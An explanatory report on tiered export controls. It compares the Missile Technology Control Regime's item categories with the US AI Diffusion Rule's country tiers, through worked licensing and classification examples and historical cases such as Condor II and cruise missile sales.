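# Graded export control tiers, from the missile regime's categories to the AI Diffusion Rule's country groups

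## Export licences and what a control tier is

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may have them. Most exports need no permission. For the rest, the exporter must apply for a licence, which officials may grant, grant with conditions or refuse.

Dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, cause much of the difficulty. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement that supplier governments announced in 1987, describes the technology of a space launcher as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile. The chips that train a translation program can also help to model a weapon. Banning such goods outright would block a great deal of harmless trade, and exporting them freely would arm rivals, so governments grade their controls. A control tier is a class of items, destinations, quantities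 or recipients subject to one level of restriction. The MTCR's members grade items, chiefly missiles and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 the United States tried grading countries in a rule on AI chips and AI models, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under its Export Administration Regulations. GAO, the congressional audit office, explains that a 2018 statute lets Commerce keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them.

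### One shipment through the American system

Suppose a server maker in Texas received an order in autumn 2025 for a rack of H100s from a data centre operator in Shanghai. The H100 is a processor that the American firm Nvidia sells for training and running AI models. Like other AI chips, it does enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel.

BIS gives exporters seven steps to follow. The longer legal version, *Steps for Using the EAR*, is based on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do.

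The Texan firm first checks whether the regulations cover the item, as they do for a chip leaving Texas. Most weapons fall under the State Department's rules instead. The regulations also exclude most software that anyone can already obtain, which can include AI models that their developers publish.

Next the firm classifies the chip, which means finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Exporters do this for themselves. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but a mistake does not excuse them from needing a licence. Anything without an entry goes into a residual class called EAR99 and usually ships freely. The entry for AI chips, number 3A090, turns on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

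TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the operation D = A × B + C, the basic step of a neural network's arithmetic. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. So 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on a datasheet, and TPP is that speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

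NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the main server version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the rate for ordinary, "dense" work is half that. BIS counts the dense rate, so the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS multiplies by bit length so that a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed at another precision. At 16 bits, the chip runs half as fast, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832.

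A chip falls in the top class of the entry if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in the top class if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, since a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

After classifying the item, the exporter looks up the destination. Most entries use the Commerce Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence. The chip entry instead specifies its own destinations, which had included China since October 2022. Delivery to a third country would not have exempted the order, because the chip rules also consider where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. The exporter must also screen the buyer and the intended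 use, because separate prohibitions bar dealings with certain named parties and certain projects, whatever the item, including items classified as EAR99.

A licence exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the shipment meets stated conditions. One exception covered some advanced chips going to China, but not top-class chips that the maker designs or markets for data centres. Nvidia advertises the H100 "for every data center", so the Texan firm would have had to apply for a licence. BIS weighs the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. In 2025, it started from a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers of such chips.

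Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the regulation's flow chart, which has four possible outcomes for a shipment: it falls outside the regulations, needs no licence, qualifies for a licence exception, or requires a licence application. Most of the rules determine which outcome applies, and the review policy matters only when an application is required.

### The ladder of review policies

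A review policy is the rule by which officials decide an application. From the mildest to the strictest, the ones that matter here are these:

| Review policy | Where officials start | What it means for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | Yes, unless they find a reason against | Paperwork, perhaps conditions, and probably a licence |
| Case-by-case review | No fixed leaning | The facts about this item, buyer and use decide |
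| Presumption of denial | No, unless the facts overcome it | Probably a refusal; the applicant must show why this sale differs |
| Strong presumption of denial | No, except on rare occasions | A good commercial case is not enough; governments must give undertakings too |
| Policy of denial | No | Little point in applying until the policy changes |

Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence. BIS used to refuse many exports of space launch equipment, including some to close allies, until new guidance moved such applications to case-by-case review. Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025) quotes a BIS official warning exporters, "It's not an automatic approval," though the official expected many exports that would once have been refused to receive licences.

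The missile regime has its own licensing standard, the strong presumption of denial. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* apply it mainly to Category I, the most sensitive class on the regime's list, and allow exports "only on rare occasions", after binding undertakings between the exporting and recipient governments.

A country can be subject to more than one licence review policy. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, BIS has a general policy of approving items for civil users and civil purposes, and a presumption of denial for items that would make a material military contribution. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most countries would have had a presumption of approval until they used up a quota of chips, and a policy of denial after that. Governments can also tighten or loosen the review policy without changing the control list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review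 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

None of these phrases fixes a rate of approval, so two governments, or two administrations of the same government, can apply the same words differently. A refusal is also not always final. BIS's *Denial of license applications* requires the agency to give written notice that it intends to refuse, with the legal basis and, as far as security allows, its reasons. The notice also lists any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider, so an applicant may still be able to make the sale by accepting a smaller order or tighter conditions.

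### What a control can be graded by

The Shanghai order ran into trouble over what the item was and where it was going. Governments can also grade by how much a buyer wants and by who the buyer is. An example of each:

- Item: a rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres faces stricter review under the MTCR than one that can carry only a light payload.
- Destination: under the AI Diffusion Rule a Japanese firm in Japan could have received an H100 without a licence, while a Chinese firm faced a presumption of denial for the same chip.
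- Quantity: the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau take 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s.
- Recipient: a validated end user, meaning a data centre owner whom BIS has approved in advance, can receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment.

The five facts that BIS tells exporters to establish do not include quantity, which is secondary for most goods but central for AI chips. BIS had reasoned since 2022 that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the Chinese military and intelligence services. For the rest of the world, BIS worried instead that somebody might assemble a cluster large enough to train one of the most advanced AI models, or let the chips or the finished model pass to a forbidden buyer.

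An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. Its designers choose how to arrange those operations, and the arrangement is often public. The model produces useful output only with the right model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Developers find these weights through training, in which they repeatedly feed data through the model while an algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the weights. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

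In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability, and controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. One H100 running continuously at its dense 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about 117 days, and in practice longer, since no cluster runs at its theoretical peak. A limit on the number of chips in a country is therefore also a rough limit on the models that anyone can train there. That limit also depends on algorithms. BIS noted that developers with better algorithms were getting more capability out of the same computing power, so the model that a given cluster can produce improves from year to year.

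Model weights are harder to control than chips because they are a file. Customs officers can count chips, and a second chip costs as much as the first, but a thief who copies the weights once can send them anywhere. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in.

### Arrangements among governments, and one government's rules

The MTCR and the AI Diffusion Rule differ in legal status as well as subject. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the MTCR as an informal, non-treaty association. Its members agree by consensus on guidelines and a common control list, and they tell one another about refusals so that no member profits from another's restraint. The regime itself issues no licences; according to its handbook, MTCR (2017), each member makes its own decisions, at its discretion and under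 its own law. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) explains that every member implements the guidelines through its national controls. For an American exporter, the strong presumption of denial therefore applies as US policy.

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that needed no other country's consent. It applied well beyond American soil because the United States claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States could also drop the rule alone, whereas changing the MTCR guidelines requires the agreement of every member. A single government's regulation cannot restrict a supplier that doesn't need that government's technology, while a multilateral arrangement can be weakened by members interpreting the same guideline differently.

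The two schemes also differ in what officials consider first. Under the MTCR, they start with the item. A large rocket meets the strong presumption of denial whether the buyer is an old ally or a stranger. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, they would have started with the destination. An H100 chip could have gone without a licence to a short list of favoured countries, within limits to most of the world, and hardly at all to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Covington, a law firm, and other commentators numbered these groups as tiers one to three. In each scheme the first consideration determines most of the outcome, although MTCR governments do also consider the buyer, and the AI Diffusion Rule covered only powerful chips and the most advanced model weights.

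The main dates are these:

- 1987: supplier governments announce the MTCR.
- 1995: the United States sorts countries into tiers for exports of supercomputers.
- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brings in the first US controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it, an announcement that GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) dates to 13 May.
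- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds most of the rule, with effect from 19 November, as the law firm's alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records.

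## How the missile regime sorts items into two categories

Foreign rocket projects around 1980 alarmed US officials. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its SLV-3 satellite launcher in 1980, and a German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. In *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Ozga (1994) lists these among the events that led the Reagan administration to seek an agreement with its allies.

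Talks began in 1983 among the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, and Canada and Japan joined later. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* dates an interim agreement to 1985, two years before the seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987. The other six in effect adopted American policy, because the regime's restrictions were nearly the same as existing American ones. At first the members were concerned only with missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and they drew the line between their two categories with that in mind.

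### The line at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The control list is the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). It has twenty numbered items, three of them reserved for future use. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and everything else is Category II.

Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, whatever their purpose. It includes ballistic and cruise missiles, satellite launchers, target drones, reconnaissance drones, and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere. Manned aircraft are exempt, regardless of how much they can carry.

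Item 2 covers the major subsystems of such machines: rocket stages, large engines and motors, guidance sets, steering systems, the re-entry vehicles that carry a warhead down through the atmosphere, and the mechanisms that arm and fire it. Some of these have thresholds. A solid-fuel motor counts if its total impulse (thrust added up over the burn) is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set counts if its error is no more than 3.33% of the range, which at a range of 300 km means half the payloads would land within 10 km of the target. That is far too inaccurate for a conventional warhead to hit a specific target, so the drafters evidently had more powerful warheads in mind. Category I also includes the production facilities, software and technical knowledge for these items.

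According to Richard Speier, an American official who spent ten years working on the rules, 500 kg is the weight of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where anyone might use nuclear missiles (*Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, 1997). Ozga cites similar reasoning in a Canadian government release, which said a new nuclear state would probably start with heavy, crude bombs. The founders also considered 300 km a workable figure for export controls. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* instead traces the distance to the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile then regarded as the least capable missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. These accounts are broadly compatible, since a slightly higher range threshold would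 have excluded the Scud from the controls.

Both numbers date from the 1980s. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that advances in drones have made them a poor benchmark, and the United States has reinterpreted the rule for some drones.

### Trading payload for range

The MTCR's members have agreed how to measure range and payload so that manufacturers can't choose a system's category by choosing the figures they advertise. Range is the greatest distance the system can travel with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. Officials ignore operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, and for a drone they count a one-way trip. Payload is everything on board that does not help keep the system flying. For a ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle, payload includes the re-entry vehicle and any decoys as well as the explosive.

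Officials reviewing an application must also take account of "the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'". A rocket flies further if it carries a lighter payload or more fuel.

Take an invented single-stage missile that its maker advertises as carrying 800 kg for 259 km. It weighs 1,200 kg empty and holds 2,000 kg of propellant, and its exhaust leaves the nozzle at 2,300 metres per second. Two textbook formulas give a rough range:

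v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

R ≈ v² / g

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at lift-off, m₁ and v are the mass and speed once the propellant is used up, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. R is the maximum range over flat ground for a launch at speed v. The formulas leave out air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, so a real missile would have a somewhat shorter range, but the trade-off between weight and distance works the same way.

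| Version | Payload | Lift-off mass | Mass after burn | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 800 kg | 4,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,594 m/s | 259 km |
| Lighter warhead | 500 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,700 kg | 1,789 m/s | 326 km |
| Longer tank (400 kg more propellant, 50 kg more metal) | 800 kg | 4,450 kg | 2,050 kg | 1,783 m/s | 324 km |

The second row is enough to put the missile in Category I, because the buyer only has to mount a smaller warhead, without modifying the missile. If a longer tank were the only way to cross the threshold, the missile would be harder to classify, because the definition of range assumes full tanks as designed, not tanks that a buyer might weld on later. Still, the US-written handbook to the list, MTCR (2017), names changes in the propellant load among the ways a missile can end up outside its maker's specifications. Iraq did something similar with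 its Scuds. According to a Nautilus Institute paper on missile defence, Iraqi engineers altered the design to get more range, and although the new missile was aerodynamically unstable, there was no evidence that this kept it from reaching the intended distance.

The trade-off between range and payload also explains why small satellite launchers are hard to classify. The MTCR handbook gives the example of a launcher that can put less than 500 kg into orbit but might carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km. By the formula above, a 300 km throw requires a speed of about 1,700 metres per second, while a low orbit requires about 7,800. A rocket that can get even a light satellite to orbital speed therefore has a lot of spare performance for carrying a heavier load over a short distance.

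### Parts that change the category of the whole

Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I, "except when the incorporated item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". Suppose a university orders a sounding rocket to carry 100 kg of instruments, far below the Category I payload threshold, and the maker fits it with the guidance set from its large satellite launcher. The rocket would then be Category I. Without this rule, a buyer who was refused the guidance set could buy the small rocket and remove the set from it.

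The exception is narrow. It isn't enough that the part is hard to remove, because a buyer who can copy it has no need to take it out. (Model weights, a possible AI counterpart to a Category I item, are about as easy to duplicate as anything could be.)

The list also lets governments treat certain Category I subsystems as Category II when they are for a harmless use, such as re-entry vehicles designed for non-weapon payloads, guidance sets for manned aircraft, or small engines that keep a satellite in position. The exporter needs a statement of the end use, and the quantity has to suit that use, so a regime that sorts by item also grades by quantity in these limited cases. An airline with ten aircraft, for example, might justify ten guidance sets and some spares, but probably not a hundred.

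### Three levels of strictness

Category II is a long and varied list, and most of the items on it have ordinary uses. It includes complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km but whose payload is too small for Category I, along with small jet engines, propellant chemicals, gyroscopes, heat-resistant ceramics, precision ball bearings, special steels and industrial mixers that hold 110 litres or more. The controls do not cover basic scientific research or technical knowledge already in the public domain.

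| What the exporter wants to send | Rule | When a government may agree |
|---|---|---|
| A production facility for Category I items | Prohibition | Not at all, "until further notice" |
| Any other Category I item | Strong presumption of denial, whatever the purpose | On rare occasions, with undertakings from both governments |
| A Category II item | Case-by-case review against listed factors | When officials judge the risk acceptable |

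The Guidelines' wording is a little confusing because members promise to consider *all* transfers of listed items case by case. Members do consider Category I applications individually, but they start with a presumption of refusal.

Speier told the senators that the reason for the prohibition was that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers of the most sensitive items. A country that imports a factory, rather than just ten missiles, can keep making missiles and sell them to others.

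The scope of the prohibition depends on definitions in the MTCR list. A production facility is an installation that brings together specially designed equipment and software, and equipment counts as specially designed only if it has no other use. A single machine that can make only a Category I rocket stage is therefore "production equipment", which falls under the strong presumption of denial. A general-purpose machine tool in the same workshop may be Category II or not on the list. According to NTI, the members agreed in 2009 to clarify what "production facilities" meant, more than twenty years after first banning the export of such facilities.

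Sources also disagree about whether the prohibition covers know-how. Speier told the Senate that it covered complete production technology as well as complete facilities, and NTI also describes production technology as prohibited. The sentence in the Guidelines mentions only facilities, and according to the MTCR's own FAQ, exporting those facilities is the only activity the Guidelines prohibit absolutely. On that reading, blueprints for a large missile are subject only to the strong presumption of denial. The difference matters because a state with competent engineers can use the blueprints to build much of the factory itself.

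### What a rare exception requires

Before a government approves a Category I export, the MTCR Guidelines require it to obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government. A promise from the buying company is not enough. The recipient government must promise to use the item only for the stated purpose, and not to change that use or modify or copy the item without the supplier's prior consent. It must also promise not to transfer the item, or any replica or derivative of it, without consent.

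The supplier government must then take responsibility for every step needed to keep the item to its stated use. This demand is the more unusual one, because an ordinary end-use certificate leaves the blame with a buyer who breaks it. If the satellite launcher is found on a military test range, the government that approved the sale has failed to meet its own commitment. That gives it a reason to inspect and follow up, and probably a reason to refuse the sale.

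The requirements for Category II are milder. If an item could contribute to delivering a weapon of mass destruction, the supplier needs the same assurances from the recipient's government, but these need not be binding, and the supplier does not have to accept responsibility for the end use. Other members do not have to agree that the occasion is rare enough to justify the transfer.

### Where the buyer comes in

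A scheme that grades items still has to deal with who is asking. The Guidelines list six factors for reviewing an application:

- concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient state's missile and space programmes;
- how much the transfer could help to develop a delivery system;
- the assessment of the end use, including the recipient's assurances;
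- any relevant multilateral agreements;
- the risk that terrorists might get hold of the item.

Nearly all of these criteria concern the recipient or what it intends to do. A government may license a batch of gyroscopes for an airline's maintenance shop and refuse an identical batch for a rocket institute.

The strong presumption of denial also applies to any listed item, and to any missile whether listed or not, if officials judge that the buyer intends it for delivering weapons of mass destruction. A Category II ball bearing can therefore face the same review policy as a complete ballistic missile. Members agreed to this rule in 1992, effective January 1993, when they extended the regime to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. A chemical or biological warhead can weigh much less than 500 kg, so a rocket well below the Category I threshold may be able to carry one.

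The extension requires officials to judge an importer's intentions, which the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes as a more difficult and more subjective task. Engineers from two governments can usually agree on whether a rocket can carry half a tonne for 300 km. Governments have much less evidence of what a foreign ministry of defence plans to do with it, and each relies on its own intelligence and has its own interests in the sale.

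Since 2003 members have also had to control items that are not on the list. An exporter needs permission to export an unlisted item if the authorities have warned that it may be intended for such a delivery system, and an exporter that knows an item is intended for this use must tell the authorities. Without this rule, a weapons programme could freely buy parts that fall just outside the listed specifications.

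### Members get no easier treatment on paper

The Guidelines cover transfers to "any destination" beyond the exporting government's jurisdiction or control. The regime's own answers state explicitly that the MTCR does not distinguish between exports to members and exports to outsiders, that membership does not entitle a country to another member's technology, and that no member is obliged to supply it. Applying the six factors may still lead to very different results for Germany and Egypt.

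Members' practice has been less uniform, at least for Category II. Ozga found in 1994 that the United States required end-use guarantees from every country except Canada, while other members assumed that a fellow member shared their worries about missiles and gave it easier access to dual-use goods. Membership also helped exporters avoid American sanctions. Since 1990 the United States has imposed these on foreign firms and governments that contribute to the spread of Category I systems, but as Speier told the Senate, the law exempted transfers that a member government had approved.

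### How the members run it

The regime has no secretariat or inspectors. According to the MTCR's *Export Controls* page, the French foreign ministry circulates the papers, members meet monthly in Paris, and the chair rotates among them. They usually hold a plenary meeting once a year. Technical experts propose changes to the list, and licensing officers and intelligence officials meet separately. Admitting new members also requires consensus.

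Nobody can punish a member for a bad decision. If one government doubts another's reading of the rules, it takes the matter up with that government directly. Members cannot veto one another's exports, and Speier noted in 1997 that they had no procedure for expelling a member, though he thought Russia had failed to meet the conditions of its membership.

The no-undercut practice is the main safeguard against members loosening their controls to compete for sales. Suppose Sweden refuses a shipment of gyroscopes and notifies the other members, and the buyer then tries a firm in Spain. Spanish officials are supposed to consult Sweden before considering the sale. They may still approve it, but they will know about the refusal, and Sweden will know that a Spanish firm made the sale. Members have shared less information about approvals. According to Ozga, in 1994 they routinely notified each other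 of refusals but only occasionally gave courtesy notice of planned Category I transfers.

Some people who worked on the regime see its looseness as a strength. Vann Van Diepen, who led American interagency work on it for many years, wrote the foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a first-hand history of the negotiations. Van Diepen thinks any arms control arrangements governments manage to negotiate in the near future are much more likely to be non-binding coalitions like this one than formal treaties.

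### Members, adherents and China

The MTCR has grown from seven founding members to 35. Most of Western Europe had joined by 1993, followed by Russia, Brazil and South Africa in 1995, South Korea in 2001 and Bulgaria in 2004. India was the last to join, in June 2016, after Italy had blocked its application the previous October. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, existing members tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation efforts and whether it has and enforces effective export controls.

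A country can also follow the Guidelines without joining. The regime lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, and NTI adds Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal ones. Other countries don't have to accept a declaration of adherence. In the early 1990s each member had its own test for recognising adherents, and the United States had recognised them only after reaching bilateral agreements with them.

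China is the most important supplier outside the regime. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), China agreed to adhere to the regime in 1992, and the United States has used sanctions against it. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and in August 2002 it published a list of items that need export approval. It applied to join in 2004. The Arms Control Association reports that the members rejected the application because Chinese firms were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea, whereas NTI describes it as still under review. As a nonmember, China applies the Guidelines at its own discretion and has no vote on what goes into Category I.

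## What the strong presumption of denial has stopped and where it gave way

Nobody outside the member governments can count how many missile sales the strong presumption of denial has prevented. Governments rarely publish refusals, and a buyer who expects one may never apply. An Arms Control Association article cites a 2002 GAO study in which 65 percent of members were failing to report refusals to one another on time. Analysts therefore judge the regime by which missile programmes ended, slowed down or carried on.

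Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists the cases that are widely seen as successes, along with the regime's worst setbacks. Sorted by outcome, the main ones are these:

| Outcome | Programme | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Condor II (Argentina, Egypt and Iraq), 1990 | The money ran out as well |
| Stopped | Taiwan's satellite launcher, 1990 | Taiwan later acquired powerful cruise missiles |
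| Stopped | Two Brazilian missile programmes, early 1990s | Brazil won American help with space launch |
| Stopped | South Africa's missile and a linked space launcher, 1994 | South Africa had also renounced nuclear weapons |
| Stopped | Libya's Category I missiles, agreed in 2003 | Libya finished the job only after Gaddafi's fall in 2011 |
| Delayed | India's long-range rockets, 1990s | India later tested a missile with a range of at least 3,500 km |
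| Limited | South Korea's missiles, held below 300 km in 2001 | The permitted range later rose |
| Carried on | Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Several still relied on foreign parts |

Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually all the successes: new leaders, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the 1991 Gulf War, or a wish to join the Western economy. On this account, which is plausible but hard to test, the regime mattered because it gave diplomats an agreed standard to press when such opportunities arose.

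Spector's list of the regime's successes includes a doubtful one, China's decision in 1992 not to send M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime's first 25 years, China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993.

Karp's overall verdict is still favourable. In the late 1980s about a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles, and by 2012 Karp counted four candidates. Several of the countries that gave up long-range missiles had the engineers to continue, and some went on building space launchers, so technical failure doesn't explain the decline. Karp gives much of the credit to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states.

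The regime's founders never expected to stop everything, and they had given up on containing the Scud before they announced the regime. About a dozen countries owned the missile by 1987, and its technology later became the hardest part of the proliferation problem. Karp reports one analyst's view that export controls could no longer halt Iran's missile programme and that imports mainly sped it up. If so, controls may have delayed the programme even though it carried on.

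### Condor II, step by step

Argentina's military government began the Condor programme in 1979 with a small rocket that it said was for weather research. The much larger Condor II came after the Falklands War of 1982. A French embargo had left Argentina with only a handful of Exocet anti-ship missiles, and according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the junta wanted to restore military pride and earn money from exports.

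Argentina couldn't build such a missile alone. Egypt's defence ministry, working with Iraqi financiers, contracted with Argentina to produce the missile, which was to have a range of 1,000 km. Argentina would develop the production site and Iraq would pay. European firms supplied technology, much of it illegally. The Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* quotes an American official as saying that the plan was to develop the missile in Argentina and then "pass the cookbook to Egypt and Iraq". The project would have created three producers, which the regime's ban on exporting production facilities aims to prevent.

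After civilian rule returned to Argentina, the air force chief kept direct control of the project, and a secret presidential decree approved it in April 1985. Two years later the seven founders announced the MTCR. They included France, Italy and West Germany, where Argentina had been buying its technology. Their governments now had a common rule to enforce against their own companies. NTI attributes the shortage of expertise and cash that followed to both the new regime and the breakdown of the funding arrangement. Egypt and Iraq withdrew their support.

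The joint project ended in 1990, but Argentina still had the hardware. President Menem's government began dismantling it, largely under international pressure, and the United States offered computer and nuclear technology in exchange. Argentina did not hand over the last "missing" parts until September 1993. The defence minister, Oscar Camilion, then told the Los Angeles Times that the dismantling was "all finished" and that Argentina would soon need a great deal of foreign technical cooperation (*Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, 1993).

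Of the other two partners, Iraq lost its missile arsenal after the Gulf War, under orders from the UN Security Council, while Egypt already had a second source in North Korea. Egypt had shipped at least two Soviet-made Scuds there for copying, and in return received drawings, technical documents and access to North Korea's production line. When Condor II ended, Egypt lost the prospect of a 1,000 km missile, but this did not stop it from learning to make Scuds.

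Condor II is probably the best example of the regime working, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The essential suppliers were in member countries, the customers stopped paying, and Washington had something Argentina wanted more than the missile. The regime had no comparable leverage over North Korea.

### The cruise missile sale to the United Arab Emirates

In the 1990s the United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range air-to-ground missile, and companies in two member countries competed to supply it. Britain at first blocked a design by GEC-Marconi because its range came too close to 300 km. FlightGlobal reported that the firm then shortened the range and that the government let the revised missile compete.

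France was less strict about its own company's offer of Black Shaheen, a version of Matra's Apache missile. Barrie, who covered the offer at the time, heard from sources close to other members that it might break the Category I guidelines "at least in spirit". The United States objected strongly. France sold the missile anyway, according to *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

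The dispute seems to have been about how to measure range. A cruise missile burns less fuel at high altitude, where the air is thin, than near the ground, so its range depends on its flight path. According to one secondhand account, which a user named Parry Brima quotes on a defence forum, Britain and France both maintained that the missile's range kept the sale within the rules. In 2002 American diplomats persuaded the members to tighten those rules by standardising how they calculate a cruise missile's range.

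Tighter wording did not prevent a similar sale. Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Storm Shadow Sale Confirmed* (2012) cites a leaked document in which the commander of the Saudi air force confirmed in October 2009 that Britain had sold his country the Storm Shadow, essentially the same missile. The blog's author considers it plainly Category I and had expected an outcry when news of the sale leaked, but heard none. Britain had once made GEC-Marconi redesign a missile because it came close to the Category I threshold. Members could object to one another's sales, but objecting took diplomatic effort, and apparently none of them thought the Saudi sale worth that effort, at least in public.

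### Space launchers

According to FAS, there is evidence that Condor II's builders could have turned it into a space rocket for small satellites by adding a liquid-fuelled third stage. A launcher and a long-range missile need much the same stages, engines and guidance, so a country that has mastered these has done most of the work of building the missile, though it still needs a re-entry vehicle.

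The MTCR Guidelines state that the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any rocket that can reach orbit could contribute, so this assurance, read literally, covers almost no space launch program. Members have had to settle the matter country by country.

The United States made South Africa give up its launcher as a condition of American support for its membership. But Brazil won American technical help for its launcher before joining in 1995, and South Korea joined in 2001 with assurances that it could build larger space boosters. Purists criticised these bargains. Karp defends them as necessary to bring countries in, and notes that nearly every new member required some adjustment.

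In 1993 the United States adopted a cruder rule for exports, which added a small country tier to an item-based control. Van Diepen explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the United States generally supplied only the space launch programmes it had already supported before 1987, those of the European Space Agency and Japan. It did not encourage newer programmes in other member countries, and it had a general policy of not supporting any outside the regime.

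President Biden loosened that policy in a memorandum on 3 January 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the memorandum took effect at once, though the government did not release its full text. According to a White House (2025) fact sheet, the memorandum directs officials to be more flexible in reviewing certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems". For launchers, officials may consider "select and vetted" partner programmes case by case. It still keeps the general policy against supporting Category I military missiles in countries outside the regime.

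It also excludes "complete production facilities" that would let the buyer make a Category I system independently. Van Diepen reads this as reaffirming the MTCR's absolute ban. The quoted wording looks narrower than that ban, though, because a plant could lack one essential capability and still count as a production facility under the regime's definition.

Van Diepen expects the new policy to hurt American firms over time by helping foreign competitors. He also expects it to make it harder for the United States to stop other countries from using the same freedom to interpret the Guidelines when they supply America's adversaries. Western governments have opposed Iran's and North Korea's space rockets on the ground that a launcher is, for practical purposes, a missile. That argument is harder to sustain now that the United States proposes to help some non-members with launchers while refusing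 to help them with missiles. A defender of the policy could answer that a vetted partner with good export controls is less likely to turn its launcher into a weapon, but this relies on officials' judgement of a government's intentions, and launchers were treated strictly largely because such judgements can be wrong.

### Large drones and the Chinese alternative

The founders included drones in the regime when most were one-way targets for testing missiles, or short-range scouts. The American MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, can circle for many hours, fire missiles and return to base. It still fell into Category I because it can carry 500 kg for more than 300 km, so its export faced the strong presumption of denial.

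The United States applied the presumption strictly. By 2018, two political scientists wrote in Good Authority, it had approved armed drones only for Britain, Italy and France. It refused requests from Jordan, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates for armed or advanced unarmed drones, and all three bought armed drones from China.

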